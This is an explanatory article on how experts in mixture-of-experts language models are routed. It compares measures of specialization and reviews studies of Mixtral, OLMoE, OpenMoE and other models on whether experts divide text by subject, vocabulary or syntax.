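# What mixture-of-experts experts specialize in

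## What is an expert, and how is its specialization measured?

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only some of its weights to process each token, which is a word or word fragment. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers use this design because it lets a model grow without a proportional increase in computation. Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) presented in *Mixtral of Experts*, has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

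Researchers disagree about whether experts divide labor by subject, as the word "expert" suggests, with one network for biology and another for law. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, contrast reports of experts that favor certain domains with analyses that trace routing mainly to token identity or syntax. Some of the disagreement comes from how specialization is measured. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed* that the field has no widely accepted metric of specialization. Two studies can use the word for different quantities.

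### The layer and its router

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a fixed token ID. The model turns the token into a hidden state, a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral), and revises that vector layer by layer. In the early layers, the vector reflects little more than the token ID. In later layers, it also reflects context, so the hidden state of "bank" in a sentence about loans differs from that of "bank" in a sentence about rivers.

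Each layer revises the hidden state twice. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both do so by addition, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Because everything enters it by addition, one can ask how much of the final vector came from one component.

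An expert has the same form as the feed-forward block it replaces. For an input $x$ it computes

$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\text{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times a factor that rises smoothly from 0 for very negative $z$ to 1 for very positive $z$. The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons, and a Mixtral expert has 14,336 of them. The first two matrices determine which neurons respond to $x$, and the third turns their activity into a vector that the layer can add back.

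The router is usually a single learned matrix. It gives each of the layer's $N$ experts a score, $s = W_r x$. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set $T$, and adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

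Mixtral has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2. OLMoE-1B-7B, the fully open model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *OLMoE*, has 64 and uses 8. The models also compute the weights differently, which affects how one reads them. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the two highest scores, so its two weights always sum to one. OLMoE applies it to all 64 scores and keeps the eight largest results without rescaling them.

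In an invented layer with four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, Mixtral's method gives the two selected experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. OLMoE's gives them 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 goes to experts that do not run. The ratio between the two weights is the same, but OLMoE's method produces a smaller output. If OLMoE's router scored all 64 experts almost equally, the eight selected would share only about an eighth of the total weight. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) say in *Mixture-of-Experts* that many models rescale the weights after selection to avoid the small output this would produce. A routing weight of 0.2 is therefore low for one of Mixtral's two selected experts but high for one of OLMoE's eight.

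The router selects experts separately for every token at every layer, so two tokens in one sentence, or two occurrences of one word, can go to different experts. Each layer has its own experts, for a total of 256 across Mixtral's 32 layers and 1,024 across OLMoE's 16. Expert 5 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 5 in the next. The number of possible selections grows quickly with the number of experts. A Mixtral layer allows 28 different pairs, while an OLMoE layer allows about 4.4 billion different sets of eight. Some other models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores, so counting their tokens doesn't show what they specialize in.

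ElKady and colleagues stress that experts develop whatever roles they have during training, rather than being predefined modules such as "the code expert", so researchers have to find those roles afterwards.

### Three meanings of "specialized"

An expert's specialization most commonly means the kind of tokens it receives. A researcher runs text through the model, records the router's choices and looks for a pattern, such as an expert that gets an unusual amount of Python code. This method is easy because the router's choices can be read directly, and most of the literature relies on it.

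A second meaning concerns what the expert contributes to the output. Selection gives an expert the opportunity to act on a token, as Herbst and colleagues put it, but the expert may still return a vector close to zero. They therefore measure the size of a contribution as

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

the routing weight times the length of the output vector. Size leaves open what the contribution does. To get at that, they project the output vector onto the model's vocabulary, a technique known as the logit lens, and read off which next tokens it makes more likely. The two views of one expert can differ sharply. Imagine an expert that receives tokens from every subject and always raises the probability of a closing bracket. Its incoming tokens would suggest a generalist, and its output a very narrow specialist. The logit lens has a weakness of its own, which is that it gives noisy readings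 in early layers, where hidden states are still far from any prediction.

Zhou and colleagues apply the second meaning to single neurons. They write an expert's weighted output as a sum with one term per neuron, $g \cdot a_j \cdot w_j$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activity on the token and $w_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. A neuron matters to the output only if all three factors are substantial. In this view, an expert need not have one specialty, because different neurons inside it can contribute to its output in different domains.

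The third meaning concerns what the model loses without the expert. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, replace one active expert's output with zero at one token and record the change in loss:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}^{(-i)} - \mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{next token})$$

Researchers call removing an expert an ablation, and they measure its effect by how much the loss rises. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 50% with the expert and 40% without it, the loss rises by $\log(0.5/0.4)$, or about 0.22. Removing an expert that adds a large vector to the residual stream can still raise the loss only slightly, because other experts supply much the same thing or because the change doesn't affect the prediction.

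A result in one of these senses does not establish the others, and there is direct evidence of a gap. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete: how often the router picks an expert, its average weight when picked, and the size and the spread of its activations. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, ablated the highest-ranked, then the lowest-ranked, and compared the damage. They did this in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and none of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable link between the statistic and the damage. The samples were small enough to miss weak effects, and Engmann and colleagues claim only the lack of a reliable link. The test also measured importance in general, not importance to a subject. Still, the results make it hard to treat a routing count as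 a measure of function.

Damage from deleting an expert also doesn't prove that the expert is specialized. If deleting it ruins a model's Spanish, the model needs it for Spanish but may use it for other things too. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes this objection to several findings of apparent domain experts, which show that an expert takes part in a language, task or behavior but not that it does nothing else.

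### Counting where tokens go

Muennighoff and colleagues define two measures for the first meaning. Domain specialization is the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert:

$$\text{Domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

A domain here is a source of text, such as arXiv papers or GitHub code. $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which expert $E_i$ is among the top $k$.

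Vocabulary specialization has the same form, with a token ID $x$ in place of the domain:

$$\text{Vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

This measure has two variants. In the input variant, $x$ is the token the model is reading. In the output variant, $x$ is the next token, either the true one or the model's prediction. The output variant still counts routing decisions and does not measure what the expert adds. Rare tokens can get misleadingly high scores, since a token that occurs twice and goes to the same expert both times scores 100%. Muennighoff and colleagues drop token IDs with fewer than ten occurrences when they list an expert's highest-scoring tokens.

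Suppose a biology collection has 10,000 tokens and OLMoE's router picks a certain expert for 2,500 of them. The expert's domain specialization is then 25%. This figure is meaningful only relative to the chance level, the share each expert would get if the router spread tokens evenly. Every token goes to $k$ experts, so the shares of all $N$ experts in a layer sum to $k$, and the average share is $k/N$. In OLMoE the chance level is 8/64, or 12.5%, so the expert in this example gets twice that. In Mixtral the chance level is 2/8, so a share of 25% would equal chance.

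The baseline also depends on the counting method. Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes count only the top-scoring expert for each token, which makes OLMoE's chance level 1/64, or about 1.6%. An expert that scores zero on this measure may still be in use, since it can run on every token as one of the other seven selected experts. For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues set the baseline for even routing at 1/8, while Muennighoff and colleagues set it at 1/4. The two baselines agree if the lower one is a share of all expert assignments, because each token is assigned to two experts.

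A share above chance does not show that the expert responds to the subject. Biology texts contain words that other texts lack, and an expert that responded only to token IDs would pick up a biology share through them. If routing depended on token ID alone, domain specialization would simply be an average of vocabulary specialization, weighted by how common each token is in the domain:

$$\text{Domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \sum_x \frac{N_{x,D}}{N_D} \times \text{Vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x)$$

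In the example, suppose one in seven biology tokens is on a list of words that always go to the expert, and the other six go there at the chance rate of 1/8. The expert then receives 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 25% of biology tokens. Counting tokens by domain cannot distinguish this expert from one that recognizes biology regardless of the wording.

### The same expert from the other side

Domain specialization measures the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert. One can also measure the share of an expert's tokens that come from the domain, which may give quite a different impression. Suppose the 10,000 biology tokens are part of a test corpus of 100,000 tokens, and the expert receives 2,500 biology tokens and 10,000 others. It handles a quarter of the biology tokens, but 80% of the tokens it handles are not biology.

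The second figure also depends on the make-up of the corpus. The table varies only the share of biology tokens, while the expert still gets 25% of biology tokens and 11.1% of all others.

| Test corpus | Share of biology tokens that go to the expert | Share of the expert's tokens that come from biology |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 biology, 90,000 other | 25% | 20% |
| 50,000 biology, 50,000 other | 25% | 69% |

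A researcher with the second corpus might well announce a biology expert, and one with the first might call it a generalist.

Domain specialization has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when an expert has no preference among domains. An expert that takes 25% of every domain's tokens scores twice the chance level on all of them. *MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026), a browser tool for viewing routing, therefore separates how often a domain uses an expert from whether it uses that expert more than other domains do. It measures the second as the base-2 logarithm of the domain's rate divided by the mean rate over six domains. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means twice the average rate, and −1 means half. Lasy and colleagues make a similar comparison by dividing a domain's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the corpus. For biology in the first corpus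 of the table, that is 20% over 10%, or 2. Dividing biology's 25% rate by the expert's overall rate of 12.5% gives the same result, because both fractions reduce to the same ratio of counts. This ratio still depends on the corpus mix. It falls to about 1.4 in the second corpus, where biology makes up half the tokens and so raises the expert's overall rate.

Other studies combine the two sides in their own ways:

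- *Routing purity*, from Falke and colleagues, takes the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from any one domain, and averages it over experts. Their domains are Wikipedias in eight languages, each with its own script or alphabet and all equal in size, which removes the problem of the mix. They also leave out roughly half of the tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, that no single language can claim.
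- *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) starts with each language's most-used experts and then divides an expert's rate for one language by the sum of its rates for all. An expert with 25% of Spanish tokens and 5% of those in each of three other languages gets 25/40, or 62.5%, for Spanish. Whether it counts as exclusive to Spanish depends on a threshold that the researcher picks.
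- *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) multiplies the share of a domain that an expert receives by the difference between its shares of domain-specific and common tokens. An expert with a quarter of the domain and a 70/30 split scores 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10. A busier one with an even split scores zero.
- Zhou and colleagues count neurons instead of tokens. They pick out the neurons that matter most to exactly one domain, and divide the domain's share of such neurons within an expert by its share across the layer. If mathematics accounts for 10% of these neurons in the layer and 30% in one expert, the expert's enrichment for mathematics is 3. No expert can be enriched for every domain at once, so heavy use alone does not make one look specialized.

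None of these is the correct measure, and a claim that "experts specialize" is hard to assess without knowing which measure it is based on. Sample size also matters. Raman and colleagues used five prompts per domain and present the patterns they saw as examples rather than established facts about the models.

### Units finer than a domain

All the measures described so far need a list of categories chosen in advance, but a model may divide text in other ways. Some research on experts therefore uses three ideas from the study of ordinary networks.

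A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. For example, a neuron that activates on both Korean text and dates of birth would be polysemantic. The terms apply to whole experts too. An expert made up of monosemantic neurons might still be polysemantic, because it can receive tokens for many unrelated reasons.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that overlap a little. For example, two dimensions can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. When two features are active together, each reads only 0.5.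 The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together, though each dimension then helps represent several features. Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experts: two topics that rarely appear in the same text could share an expert without much interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, separate network, which researchers train to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

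$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first step computes a strength for every dictionary entry, or latent, and sets all but the largest few to zero. The second rebuilds the hidden state from those that remain, and training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues trained for OLMoE have 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on any token. Ideally, each latent has one meaning, so the hidden state of "bank" might be rebuilt from "financial institution", "singular noun" and "formal English". Researchers can then test which latents predict that the router will pick a given expert, without needing a list of domains. Lasy and colleagues argue that the method suits this task especially well because a linear router can use only information that a linear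 map can read, and latents are directions that such a map can read. The results depend on the quality of the dictionary. Of the five layers of gpt-oss-20b that they examined, the one where the autoencoder rebuilt hidden states worst was also the one where its latents predicted routing worst.

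## Do experts divide text by subject?

If a model had one expert for biology and another for philosophy, it would route texts on the two subjects quite differently.

In Mixtral, the choice of experts looks much the same across subjects. Jiang and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a public collection of text sorted by source, in the model's first layer, a middle layer and its last layer (0, 15 and 31). In all three, the experts received very similar shares of arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers. The result surprised Jiang and colleagues, and it is more notable because the sources also differ in form. The arXiv papers contain LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas, while the abstracts are mostly plain prose.

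Only DM Mathematics, a set of artificial math problems, stood out slightly. The difference was clearest in the first and last layers, where hidden states stay close to the token the model is reading or about to predict. Jiang and colleagues think the problems' narrow, artificial language is probably the cause. That seems right, since arXiv papers also contain a lot of mathematics and did not stand out.

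### Other models, other answers

The results for OLMoE are very different. Muennighoff and colleagues found that many experts received far more or far less than the 12.5% of tokens expected by chance on arXiv papers and GitHub code. The first expert in layer 0 received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. The experts received much more even shares of tokens from C4, a general crawl of the web.

Muennighoff and colleagues also ran Mixtral, and its experts stayed close to their chance level of 25% in every layer and every domain. The texts and the measure were the same for both models, so the gap between OLMoE and Mixtral must come from the models. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is upcycling, the practice of starting all experts as copies of one trained network.

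OLMoE's experts may still have preferences on ordinary text, even though they take even shares of C4. An expert that took 20% of the tokens in recipes and 5% of those in sports reports would get 12.5% of a collection split equally between the two. A web crawl mixes thousands of topics, and load balancing during training pushes each expert's total toward the average. The preference can be seen only in a collection with a narrow range of text.

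OpenMoE, an open model with 32 experts per layer, is closer to Mixtral. On RedPajama, a training collection sorted by source, one of its experts slightly favors code and another slightly favors books, but most handle similar shares of each source. Most also handle similar shares of four programming languages (Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python). These results are from one layer, but the other layers look similar. Since OpenMoE's developers trained it from scratch, upcycling can't be the only reason for weak domain specialization.

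OpenMoE's experts, by contrast, do divide text by human language. On TED talks in 12 languages, the router strongly favors experts 5 and 16 for both simplified and traditional Chinese, and it favors expert 14 for both Japanese and Korean. The talks are translations of one another, so differences in subject can't explain this pattern. OpenMoE's tokenizer usually assigns different token IDs to different languages, so differences in vocabulary can explain it.

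Lasy and colleagues repeated the Pile test in 2026 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 4 of 32 experts per layer. They processed about 10 million tokens from 16 sources and examined layers 4, 12 and 20. For each pair of an expert and a source, they computed the ratio of shares described earlier, where 1 means no preference. The ratios cluster tightly around 1. Some experts have much higher ratios for particular sources, such as GitHub or arXiv, but most pairs lie at or below 1. Lasy and colleagues plot this spread but do not quantify it.

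Lasy and colleagues argue that if each source had its own dedicated experts, most ratios would lie near 0 and a few would be many times higher than 1. The plot doesn't show this pattern, which is good evidence against experts that serve only one source but weaker evidence against milder specialization. If there were 16 sources of equal size and every expert received one of them at twice the normal rate, each expert's other 15 ratios would average 14/15, or 0.93. About 94% of all ratios would lie close to 1, so a plot would look tightly clustered even though every expert clearly specialized. Lasy and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's own categories may not match the Pile's division into sources.

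### How vocabulary can pass for subject

Vocabulary alone can raise an expert's share of a domain, as in the earlier biology example, and so make two domains look different. Consider an invented layer with a chance level of 12.5% and a router that sees only token IDs. It sends every "=" sign to one expert, and it sends that expert 12.5% of all other tokens. Suppose that "=" makes up 6% of the tokens in a collection of code and 0.1% of those in a collection of news. The expert's domain specialization is then

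$$\text{code: } 0.06 \times 1 + 0.94 \times 0.125 \approx 17.8\%$$

$$\text{news: } 0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.125 \approx 12.6\%$$

The expert's share of code is about 40% higher than its share of news, although the router receives no information about whether the text is code or news. If the router also sent this expert every line break, and line breaks made up 10% of code and 2% of news, the shares would be 26.5% and 14.3%, and a researcher could easily conclude that the expert specializes in code.

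Comparing each token with itself would reveal the mistake:

| Token | Share sent to the expert in code | Share sent to the expert in news |
|---|---|---|
| "=" | 100% | 100% |
| Line break | 100% | 100% |
| Any other | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The domain makes no difference to any row. If the router responded to subject, it would send some tokens to the expert more often in one domain than in the other. Jiang and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues, and Lasy and colleagues all compare total shares by source, so their domain tests cannot distinguish the two cases.

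Real models contain experts much like the invented one. The OpenMoE expert that slightly favors code also strongly favors "=" and line breaks. In layer 7 of OLMoE, text from GitHub and arXiv often activates the same experts, which would be odd if experts divided text by subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found that one of these experts seems to specialize in measurements, with tokens such as "sq" and "GHz". Such terms are common in scientific papers and probably in some code, but rarer in books, which seldom activate the expert.

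Because of this confound, similar shares across subjects, as in Mixtral, don't mean that the experts are interchangeable. Philosophy and biology texts have most of their running words in common, including words such as "the" and "of", so a router that sorted tokens purely by ID would send similar shares of both subjects to each expert.

### The standing committee

Three studies from 2026 used benchmark questions instead of large collections of text and reached conflicting conclusions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that domain specialization is much less common than researchers believe. They examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they sorted into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

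By default, they recorded the routing weights at the last token of each question and averaged them by domain. An expert became a candidate if its average weight put it among the layer's top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). They then kept the candidates that best combined high average rank with low variation between domains. They call this group the layer's standing committee.

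Every layer in all three models had such a committee, with between one and five members. Wang and colleagues state that it "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but their figures for individual layers support a weaker claim:

| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where it has a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
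| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 shared | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

These are still large shares for so few experts. The nine domains also had most of their leading experts in common. Wang and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both of two sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.87 in each model. For OLMoE, which uses eight experts, that means two domains typically had seven or eight of their top eight in common.

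This seems to conflict with the results of Muennighoff and colleagues, who found strong domain differences in the same model. They also found that the model used its experts fairly evenly on C4. If a few experts dominated all text, they would have processed a noticeably larger share of the tokens there. The results probably differ because Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token in a text, while Wang and colleagues' committee analysis used only the last token of a question. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:". If these did, the router received the same token in the same role in all nine domains, so similar routing would be unsurprising.

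The concentration of the weights fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 if a single expert gets all of it. For OLMoE, the coefficient averages 0.90. A layer that gave equal weight to the same eight experts on every question, and none to the other 56, would score 0.875. The weights are averaged over many questions, so the router must have picked nearly the same experts almost every time to produce such a high figure.

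Benchmark questions are short and share much of their syntax and layout. An MMLU question about law and one about chemistry both pose a problem, list four options, and may differ in only a few content words. Wang and colleagues addressed this objection by running a second test with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight in the layers they report, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on the exam format.

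However, the members of the committees depend on the text. In eight of the 14 layers with published results for both tests, the two committees share at least one expert, and in the other six they share none. That is far more overlap than one would expect by chance among 64 experts, so a few experts probably do have a broad role. But the committees change a lot between exams and web pages, so they are not very permanent. The web test grouped texts by language, with English and Russian together in one group, so it provides no further evidence about subjects.

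Wang and colleagues then tested whether the committees matter by suppressing them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to 36–38%. In the late layer, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four options. The model seems to have lost its ability to respond properly rather than its knowledge of any subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or experts outside the committee that are used equally often.

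The method also searches only for generalists. Finding some in every layer doesn't rule out specialists among the other experts, which in OLMoE receive more than half of the weight in every layer. Wang and colleagues think that experts outside the committee handle domain knowledge, though they found that technical terms were spread over many experts instead of going reliably to one.

### Two searches for domain experts

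Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for specialists directly. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three tasks: labeling the emotion in lines of television dialogue, answering MMLU questions and solving grade-school math problems. Their score for expert $i$ on domain $D$ is

$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

where $A_i$ is the rate at which the router picks the expert and $H_i$ is the average of $-p \log p$, with $p$ the expert's share of the weight among the selected experts. The score should be high for an expert that the router picks often and with certainty. Hu and colleagues found that general experts dominated in all three domains and that only a minority showed a strong preference. By a "domain expert" they mean one that a domain uses relatively heavily, not one that it uses exclusively.

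Hu and colleagues also concluded that Mixtral was more specialized than the other two models, which is surprising given its flat results on The Pile. Part of the reason may be how the score works. If a router spread tokens evenly and gave all selected experts equal weight, each expert would score about 0.16 in Mixtral but only 0.07 in DeepSeek-MoE, because Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts on each token. Their interpretation is also confusing, because they cite Mixtral's unusually low scores as evidence of specialization, when by definition a high score indicates it. This ranking is therefore weak evidence.

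Their intervention is more persuasive. They multiplied the router's scores for the domain experts by a factor such as 1.2 to strengthen them or 0.8 to weaken them. Accuracy rose with the first change and fell with the second in all nine combinations of model and task. Some results were:

| Model and task | Unchanged | Domain experts strengthened | Domain experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, emotion | 51.4% | 54.6% | 44.1% |
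| DeepSeek-MoE, math | 84.6% | 86.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | 60.1% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

This suggests that the chosen experts contribute to the task, but it doesn't show that they are specific to it. Hu and colleagues did not report how weakening the math experts affected the emotion task, or the effect of adjusting random experts. They also tested "driver" experts, selected by how much a small change to the routing scores altered the model's output. In math, strengthening these gave exactly the same accuracy as strengthening the domain experts in all three models. Either the two groups largely coincided or the table contains an error, so the figures don't show what domain preference adds.

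*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* reports domain-specific experts in all ten models it covers, which range from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. The main test used a tenth of the math questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The method estimates how strongly each token in a question affects the model's loss and labels the most influential ones "domain-specific". It then finds the expert that best combines frequent use with a preference for those tokens, and triples that expert's routing weight. Accuracy improved in every model, by 3% to 45%.

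The result is striking for a change to one expert, but the selection method does not compare domains. A token counts as domain-specific if it matters to a math question, even if it has nothing to do with mathematics. An expert that handled the most informative words in every subject would therefore score highly in mathematics, biology and law. The study also lacks a control that triples the weight of a random expert.

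Other results in the same study weaken the case for subject experts. The unmodified gpt-oss-20b answered 76.4% of the biology questions correctly. Strengthening the 20 top-ranked experts raised this to 78.7%, but strengthening only the top 5 or top 10 lowered it to between 73% and 74%. If the ranking picked out biology experts, strengthening the highest-ranked ones should have helped. Cutting the weights of the 20 experts to a tenth should also have hurt performance, but accuracy rose slightly from 76.4% to 77.0%.

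The largest gain on MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b's improvement from 50.2% to 79.2% in chemistry, also has an alternative explanation. A rival method, which strengthens experts associated with the model's reasoning process rather than with any subject, reached 78.0%. The unmodified model was probably failing for some reason unrelated to its knowledge of chemistry, and several different changes could fix that.

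### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. OLMoE and Mixtral behave differently on the same texts under the same measure, so differing definitions can't explain that gap. The cause is less clear. Like OLMoE, OpenMoE was trained from scratch and has many more experts than Mixtral, but it shows only slight domain preferences. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both use an eighth of their experts per token, and their results still look different, though they were also measured differently.

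Differences between models can't explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Muennighoff and colleagues found strongly specialized experts in OLMoE, while Wang and colleagues found a stable group of generalists. Both can be right, because the first study counted all the tokens in arXiv papers and computer code, and the second weighed the final tokens of exam questions. Mixtral looks almost uniform in two studies and comparatively specialized in a third that used another score. In these cases, differences in the measure and the text explain the conflict.

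The effect of the measure is harder to separate from that of the domain labels, because most studies changed both. But the labels clearly matter. The strongest domain differences in OLMoE are for arXiv and GitHub, which have distinctive markup and symbols as well as distinctive subjects. Hu and colleagues' domains, which include dialogue and math problems, differ in task and format. Wang and colleagues' nine domains share a format, which makes differences harder to find. A label like "code" may also be too broad if experts respond to something narrower, such as a single programming language.

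Some experts in some models receive far more of certain kinds of text than they would by chance, but experts that handle only one subject are rare, if they exist at all. It is still unclear whether these preferences are for subject, because the domain counts don't separate a text's topic from its vocabulary and format. A better test would apply the same measure to several models, using texts that differ in subject but not in layout, and compare how each model routes the same token across those texts.

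## Do experts respond to particular tokens, grammar or position?

If vocabulary accounts for many of the differences between domains, routing should follow individual tokens more closely than subjects, as it does in the OpenMoE model. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of the 32 experts received a few selected tokens. Each token went mostly to a handful of experts. The tokens included "ed", which ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an", which can be a word of its own or the start of "another". They concluded that the router works from the token ID and not from high-level meaning, which they call context-independent specialization.

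They also checked that these tokens were not unusual. For each token ID, they computed the standard deviation of its shares across experts, which is zero if the router spreads the token evenly and grows as the router concentrates it. Most token IDs had fairly high standard deviations. They included only tokens that occurred more than 128 times, because rare ones look concentrated by chance.

As in the domain test, the plots show only one layer because the others looked similar. However, *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that token identity mainly determines routing in the input layers, while routing in the middle layers clearly depends on context.

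OpenMoE's router also sends similar tokens to the same expert. The ten favorite tokens of expert 31 include "can", "will" and "would", and those of expert 30 include "have", "has" and "had". These words all have different token IDs, so a router that treated IDs as arbitrary labels would have no reason to group them. A linear router groups them almost automatically. If $w_i$ is the row of the router matrix that scores expert $i$, its scores for two hidden states $x$ and $x'$ can differ by at most

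$$|w_i \cdot x - w_i \cdot x'| \le \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. The router gives similar vectors similar scores, so it usually sends them to the same experts. Routing by token can therefore look like routing by grammar or meaning, even if the router ignores the rest of the sentence.

The lists of each expert's top tokens are full of commas, line breaks and other very common tokens, so they probably reflect frequency as well as specialization. They also show that the same token doesn't always go to the same experts. The line break is a top token for at least three experts, although OpenMoE sends each occurrence of a token to only two.

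Xue and colleagues repeated the token test on two other models. DeepSeek-MoE showed the same strong concentration, but Mixtral did not. They suggest that upcycling explains the difference, partly because the original network learns to represent meaning before the router starts to learn. Consistent with this, Muennighoff and colleagues found stronger vocabulary specialization in OLMoE than in Mixtral. However, Xue and colleagues had only secondhand evidence that Mixtral was upcycled, and they did not test the explanation by training a model with and without upcycling.

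Mixtral's router responds to particular tokens to some extent. Jiang and colleagues took samples of Python code, mathematics and English and colored each token by the expert it went to. Indentation tokens in the code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert even though they consist of several tokens. Jiang and colleagues took these patterns as a sign of routing by syntax, but a few samples aren't enough to tell how common it is.

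### Word lists from OLMoE

The most vivid evidence for specialized experts comes from layer 7 of OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues listed the tokens with the highest vocabulary specialization for ten of the layer's 64 experts, using a sample of C4 web text. They counted only the top-scoring expert for each token, so the chance level is 1.6%.

| Expert | Some of its top input tokens | Apparent theme |
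|---|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), pray (81%), Quran (80%) | Religion |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%), Asia (87%) | Places |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%), wife (70%) | Family |
| 37 | Sunday, Christmas, Olympic, rugby (all 100%) | Dates and sports |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), And (44%), But (38%) | Connecting words |
| 27 | Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, among others (mostly 100%) | Non-Latin characters |

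Expert 27 seems to respond to the written form of a token, while the family words look nothing alike and share only their meaning and use. For other experts, it is hard to tell whether they respond to form or meaning. Expert 7 receives every capitalized "Him", a spelling that is itself a clue to religious text. Expert 43 receives every "ijan", a fragment that means nothing alone but comes almost exclusively from "Azerbaijan". The router could have learned that this token ID belongs with place names, or it could be using information from the preceding fragments.

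The grouping seems to go beyond token IDs. "God" appears twice in the list for expert 7, presumably because the tokenizer has separate IDs for the word with and without a space in front. Both versions go mostly to that expert, at 90% and 77%.

Expert 0's list has "pills", "mg", "login", "password" and "Essay" near the top. These words have little in common in grammar or meaning, but they all appear frequently in web spam. An expert may therefore respond to words that occur on the same kinds of pages, which would make it hard to separate specialization in vocabulary from specialization in domain. Muennighoff and colleagues make a similar connection for expert 3, which is among the three most active experts in its layer when the model processes books. Family words are much more common in books than in scientific papers or code.

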